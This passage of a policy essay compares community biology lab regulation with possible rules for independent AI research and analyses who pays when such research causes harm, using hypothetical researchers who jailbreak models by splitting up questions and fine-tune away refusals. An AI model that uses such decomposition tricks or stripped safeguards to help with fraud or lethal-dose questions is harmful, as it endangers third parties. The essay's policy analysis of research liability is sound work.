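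The duty to notify premises was already much older than the labs. *The Health and Safety (Fees) Regulations 1999* (1999) set a charge of £150 for notifying premises under regulations from 1992. The charge rose to £200 under the regulations of 2000, and *The Health and Safety (Fees) Regulations 2012* (2012) set it at £472. The steepest rise therefore came before or just as the first labs appeared. By 2016, the charge was £491, only 4% more than in 2012, according to *Fees for notifications and applications under the 2014 GMO Regulations*. The movement grew while essentially the same requirement was in force, which counts against the claim that the requirement killed it.

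The fee was also small compared with a lab's other costs. London Hackspace's *Biohacking FAQ* mentions around 40 members paying £10 a month, so the 2016 fee would have equalled about five weeks of their dues. The lab had to pay it only once per site.

Labs also kept opening after the supposed peak. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge’s first community biology lab opens to new members* (2018) announced the Cambridge lab in March 2018. If London's was the first community lab to notify, in 2015, the known number of notified labs had risen from one to two by 2022, while the number of labs of all kinds fell. Others may have notified and closed in between, but the figure of two is not evidence that the number of notified labs fell.

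The people Eireiner interviewed gave other reasons. Organizers agreed that money was the biggest problem, and several had seen their rent rise or had to leave a building. The pandemic then cut membership sharply, so the labs lost volunteers as well as dues. MadLab in Manchester gave up biology because better opportunities came up in other fields. London Biohackspace was also short of money. It sold £3 tickets to talks that it hoped would "keep the community together", explaining that it had to cover the cost of the room.

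Community labs also closed in Canada, which didn't have Britain's notification duty. Montreal's lab shut its space in 2022, Toronto's group went quiet, and Ottawa's lost the use of a public library during the pandemic. Germany had stricter rules than Britain, but its movement was growing. Comparing only three countries that differ in many ways can't settle the matter, but these cases don't fit the idea that notification was the main cause of closures.

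Regulation may have made the labs' other problems worse. A lab that moves must submit a new premises notification, so one that lost its building to a rent increase faced the fee and forms again while it was looking for money. Organizers with full-time jobs elsewhere also had to handle the regulatory paperwork, along with many other tasks. One organizer told Eireiner that no British policy had been a barrier, and praised HSE's guidance as more detailed than anything in the United States. The same person called the barriers to starting "very, very, very high", because people in Britain can't begin at home as Americans can. These remarks can both be true, since an established lab may find the rules easy to follow even if beginners have nowhere to start. But nearly all the study's long quotations from Britain come from this person, so it is hard to know how widely others shared either view.

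On this evidence, notification probably didn't close the labs whose organizers Eireiner reached. The evidence can't show how many people read the requirements and never opened a lab. HSE keeps a public register of notifications, so a researcher could count the community labs that joined or left it each year and ask the organizers of those that left why they stopped. Finding people who never applied would be harder, but old mailing lists and forums might contain some of their names.

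### What carries over to AI

Canada's use of personal contact would be the easiest practice for AI regulators to copy. One of the Germans Eireiner interviewed wanted to talk to officials but didn't know where to start, and asked her for a name: "Someone? Anyone?" Lower Saxony and Baden-Württemberg name offices that answer questions, but at the end of a notice about fines and prison, a discouraging place to look for help. A government AI institute could name an official who answers unaffiliated researchers' questions before they start. Owen, for example, could ask that official whether uploading one of his altered models would break any law. The official should tell him at the outset what they would pass on to the police, since the FBI's experience suggests that people will wonder.

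Regulators and community labs need to be able to reach each other. British regulators told Eireiner that some labs never answered their messages, and members called groups that looked active online but replied to nobody "zombie spaces". The Saturday group should publish an address that someone checks and choose a second person to take over when the first gets busy.

Fixed fees and paperwork need more care because they burden the smallest groups most. A British university and a volunteer lab each pay £538 for their first premises, but the university's existing notification may also cover its next project. If an AI regulator charged that much for registration, each member of the Saturday group would owe about £54, while Owen, who has no job, would owe all of it. He would also have to complete the forms alone, while the group could share the work. A regulator could waive the fee for low-risk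 work and provide a completed example of each form, so that volunteers wouldn't have to interpret the regulations alone, as the London volunteers did.

British and German rules are also written for organizations that work in a fixed place. A form that requires a responsible employee and a safety committee makes little sense for Owen, who would have to fill every role himself. A notification tied to a building would be almost useless for AI, since he could move a model from his spare room to a rented server in another country in an afternoon. An AI rule should apply to a named person and a described project, and should let an outside adviser take the place of a committee. A university or nonprofit could also take in a group like the Saturday volunteers, as the Technical University of Munich did with bio.kitchen.

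Germany's amateurs could give up genetic engineering and still have plenty of interesting biology to do, which probably made the law easier to obey. Owen could likewise continue nearly all of his research on why refusals fail under a rule against training models on material about weapons. A general ban on fine-tuning would prevent most of that research, and he could break it at home without buying a kit or renting lab space.

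## Who should pay when independent research causes harm

Registration and limits on fine-tuning apply before harm occurs. The four positions lead to different answers about who should pay afterward. Supporters of self-governance would keep ordinary lawsuits but add insurance, and would give researchers some credit for following a review board's advice. A developer's safe harbor helps less here, because a company can waive only its own claims, and the injured person is usually a third party. The screening plans in Congress would shield licensed evaluators from most suits over catastrophes. Advocates of restriction can argue that lawsuits come too late and are often brought against people who can't pay.

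### Three kinds of liability

Under negligence law, people pay if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused harm. Strict liability doesn't depend on care, so a company that blasts rock with dynamite generally pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Product liability, which applies to those who make or sell defective products, is often strict. The injured person then has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

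Suppose Marta publishes her trick of splitting up questions, and a reader uses it to find out how much of a drug would be fatal. Product liability is unlikely to apply to her, because courts distinguish information from products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Similarly, neither information nor "the mere source code of software" counts as a product under the European Union's new liability rules, according to a passage reproduced by Lexaris.

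Marta could face a negligence claim, and much would depend on how she published. If she told the developer first, waited the usual 90 days and left out her exact prompts, she would have good evidence that she took care.

Owen is more exposed because he would release something that people can run. But strict product liability in the United States mostly applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and he gives his models away as a hobby. Negligence is therefore his main risk too.

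### A stranger uses Owen's model for fraud

Owen uploads a model with weakened safeguards so that others can check his paper. A stranger downloads it, uses it to write messages that seem to come from a bank, and defrauds 200 people of an average of $5,000 each. The police never find the stranger, so the victims sue Owen for negligence in an American court.

The victims first have to show that Owen owed them a duty of care. People generally have no duty to stop strangers from committing crimes, but they usually must take reasonable care when their own actions create a risk. Owen would say that he only published research. The victims would answer that he could have published the paper without the weights, or sent the weights only to researchers who asked.

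They would have little trouble showing that misuse was foreseeable. Owen reported in his paper how many harmful requests the model still refuses, so the paper would be their best evidence that he knew what he was releasing.

Owen would then argue that the stranger's crime broke the chain of causation between his upload and the losses. A crime sometimes does, but American courts generally don't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the master key in the lobby would struggle to avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

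Owen has better defenses. The victims must show that his model made a difference, and people had already shared thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. A polite message that appears to come from a bank also looks harmless, so a model with all its safeguards might have written it. The victims also lost only money, and courts are reluctant to make a careless person pay for a stranger's financial loss when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

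The victims would therefore probably lose. Their case would be stronger if the model had helped someone cause an injury, or if it were the first stripped version of a new leading model and the criminal had no good substitute.

They would rather sue the company that trained the original model, because it has money. That company could also foresee misuse. Before releasing gpt-oss, for instance, OpenAI fine-tuned the model until it refused almost nothing. But a developer can reply that its safeguards worked when it released the model, and that Owen and the criminal both acted later. It would also have Owen's defenses about causation and financial loss.

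### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products marketed after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from December 9.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to the recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. It is uncertain whether model weights qualify. The recital describes software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on, but many open-weight models come without their training code and with limits on their use.

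Owen may not need the exclusion. Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they then put it on the market or into service, and the directive defines both as commercial activities. A hobbyist's free upload normally isn't commercial. Charging for the model would be, and supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes is too, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024). If Owen asked people for their names before sharing his weights, he should use those names only to check who is asking.

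The directive would not cover the fraud victims' stolen savings anyway. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A victim who developed a medically recognized psychological illness could claim for the illness, though probably not for the money. National negligence laws continue to apply alongside the directive.

When a model contributes to an injury, the original developer is the more likely target of a lawsuit. A company that gives a model away can still be acting commercially, and it doesn't owe less because a third person's act also contributed to the harm. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the model left its control. But the directive counts a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorized it, and a victim could argue that an open license authorizes modifications. If courts accepted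 this untested argument, a company that invites the public to alter its model would remain responsible for some of the alterations.

### American bills on people who modify models

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would be much tougher on someone like Owen. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, even for personal use, and it has no exception for free software. Developers would be liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for systems that are unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse them in foreseeable ways. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so the fraud victims could claim their savings.

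The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* presents this as a simple swap in which whoever makes the change takes the developer's place. But under the bill's definition, a change is substantial only if the developer neither authorized it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. People in the field know that fine-tuning can remove refusals, and many licenses allow it. The original developer might therefore lose its exemption, while Owen could argue that his change wasn't substantial. The European directive creates a similar problem because its test depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in its initial risk assessment.

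The main House proposals leave the question of who pays to existing law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, defines a fine-tuner as the developer of the fine-tuned model, but only to determine which state laws the draft would override. It explicitly preserves state common-law remedies, which include negligence suits. The FRONTIER Act likewise lets states apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

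The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the fraud.

| Rules | Owen, after a free upload | The original developer | Stolen savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence law | Liable if careless | Liable if careless | Usually not covered |
| EU directive | Probably not liable | Liable for a defect within its control | Not covered |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable, if his change was substantial | Not strictly liable if his change alone caused the harm | Covered |

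### Defendants without money

Suppose the victims win and Owen owes them $1 million. He is between jobs, and a court can collect only $3,000 from him. Each victim gets $15, before legal costs. Few lawyers would accept such a case, so the victims might never sue. Mehlman and colleagues see the same problem in amateur biology, where an experimenter may be unknown, abroad or without assets.

Liability also does little to make Owen careful. If his upload has a 1% chance of leading to $1 million in losses, the expected harm is $10,000, but his own expected loss is 1% of $3,000, or $30. A $100 precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for everyone else, but it would cost him more than he stands to lose. The threat of a lawsuit would affect Marta much more because she has a salary and perhaps a house, although her work is less dangerous. Liability therefore tends to deter people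 with more to lose, rather than those whose work is more dangerous.

The AI LEAD Act has a partial remedy, which would let victims recover from whoever deployed the system if the developer is insolvent. A company that built a customer service chatbot on Owen's model might have to pay in his place, which would give it a reason to check the model first. This doesn't help when the person using the model is a criminal nobody can find.

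### Group insurance

Insurance can pay for harm when the researcher doesn't have the money. Mehlman and colleagues note that the National Association of Rocketry, the Academy of Model Aeronautics and the home brewers' association all offer their members liability insurance. They suggest that a biology review board could arrange similar cover for people who submit their plans, and insure its own volunteers against claims over experiments they had reviewed. Someone would have to fund this insurance. Mehlman and colleagues attribute the closure of the biologists' free advice service to insurance costs.

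Rocketry may be easier to insure than AI research. As Mehlman and colleagues explain, federal rules limit how high the rockets may fly and how much propellant toy rockets may carry. These limits help an insurer estimate the worst likely accident. The harm from an altered model has no such limit, because thousands of people can copy it and many of them could misuse it at once. Insurers also need records of past claims to set a price, and AI research has hardly any useful accident data. A policy could partly address these problems by capping the payout and excluding the release of weights. It would then cover Marta's publications and the Saturday group's private experiments, but not uploading weights, which is the activity most likely to hurt someone.

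It is unclear whether any insurer offers AI researchers a policy like the rocketry ones. Security consultants can buy professional liability insurance, but it is designed for paid client work. Home insurance typically covers injuries and property damage, so it would be a poor fit for fraud losses. The Saturday group could describe its work to several brokers and ask for quotes. It would probably need to incorporate first so that it could buy a policy as a group.

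### A presumption for approved experiments

Mehlman and colleagues also want courts to presume that an experimenter acted reasonably if a review board approved the experiment or the experimenter followed the board's advice. An injured person could rebut this presumption with eyewitness testimony or physical evidence that the experimenter had ignored the approved plan or left out a change the board recommended. Experimenters would remain liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly.

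This could work well for AI because the evidence would be better. The Saturday group's server log would show whether members ran the experiment their reviewers had approved. If a board approved Owen's private measurements and he then uploaded the model, the victims could easily prove that he had gone beyond what the board had approved.

The case is harder if the board carelessly approved the upload. Owen would then have followed the plan exactly, and the victims would have no obvious way to rebut the presumption. Courts should therefore also let victims rebut it by showing that the board lacked relevant expertise or that Owen withheld something important from the board. Otherwise, a group of friends could call themselves a review board and make it harder for people they harm to sue them.

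### The shield for licensed evaluators

The June draft would give licensed evaluators far more protection than this. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft combined a liability shield with mandatory audits twice a year. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, and the shield's wording is almost unchanged.

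Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a licensed verification organization would be immune from all federal and state claims over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. An organization that followed its legal obligations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue the organization, even for willful misconduct.

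The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The June draft required victims to describe misconduct involving a "covered countermeasure", that law's term for such products. The July bill helps victims a little by dropping this detailed pleading rule. But it also drops a clause that would have ended the section after three years, so the shield would be permanent.

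The definition borrowed from the medical law sets a higher bar than recklessness, so a reckless evaluator would keep its immunity. The medical law also created a fund to compensate injured people, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

The immunity does not cover unlicensed researchers or the auditors of smaller developers. Subcontractors would share the license holder's duties but perhaps not its immunity, because only organizations that held a license at the time are immune. Specialists who work for an evaluator should ask who would pay if they made a mistake.

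There are good reasons to give unlicensed researchers less protection. A licensed evaluator has passed the government's checks and can lose its license for poor work. It also has to judge models that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and few organizations would accept that job without some protection. Owen has passed no such checks, and nobody requires him to publish a model.

These reasons don't justify denying unlicensed researchers all protection, since a warning like Marta's is less likely to endanger anyone than an evaluator's approval. The law could give limited protection from ordinary negligence claims to researchers who report flaws in good faith, if they followed published disclosure rules. It should not protect the release of altered weights, which creates a new danger instead of describing an existing one.

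### Losses that fall on victims

Any liability shield leaves some of the loss with the people who were hurt. They didn't choose the experiment, they usually gain nothing directly from it, and they may be less able to afford the loss than the researcher. If society benefits from independent research, it seems unfair to make a few fraud victims pay for it.

Supporters can reply that protection should stop at recklessness, as it does in Mehlman and colleagues' proposal. Suppose Owen misconfigures a folder and a stranger copies a model from it. He was careless, so he would still be protected. But he should lose all protection if he uploads the model after a reviewer warns him that it gives useful help with pathogens, because that is reckless. Under this rule, people could still sue over the worst conduct, and not every honest mistake would be ruinous. However, anyone harmed because of the misconfigured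 folder would get no compensation.

How much victims lose when a researcher is shielded from liability depends on what the researcher could have paid. Shielding Owen costs each of the 200 victims about $15. Shielding someone with a $1 million insurance policy could cost victims everything they would have recovered. A fairer shield would therefore cap a careless researcher's liability at the amount of their insurance and require a minimum level of cover. Victims could collect from the insurer, and Marta wouldn't lose her house over an honest mistake.

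A compensation fund could pay for losses above the cap. The European directive lets countries use such funds, preferably financed without public money, when the liable person is insolvent. Existing schemes compensate people harmed by medicines that weren't defective, according to a recital in the text published by the Council of the European Union. Companies that release powerful open-weight models could finance a similar fund, since they profit from wide use and know that people will alter their models. Contributions should rise with a model's measured risk, so a company that filtered dangerous material out of its training data would pay less.
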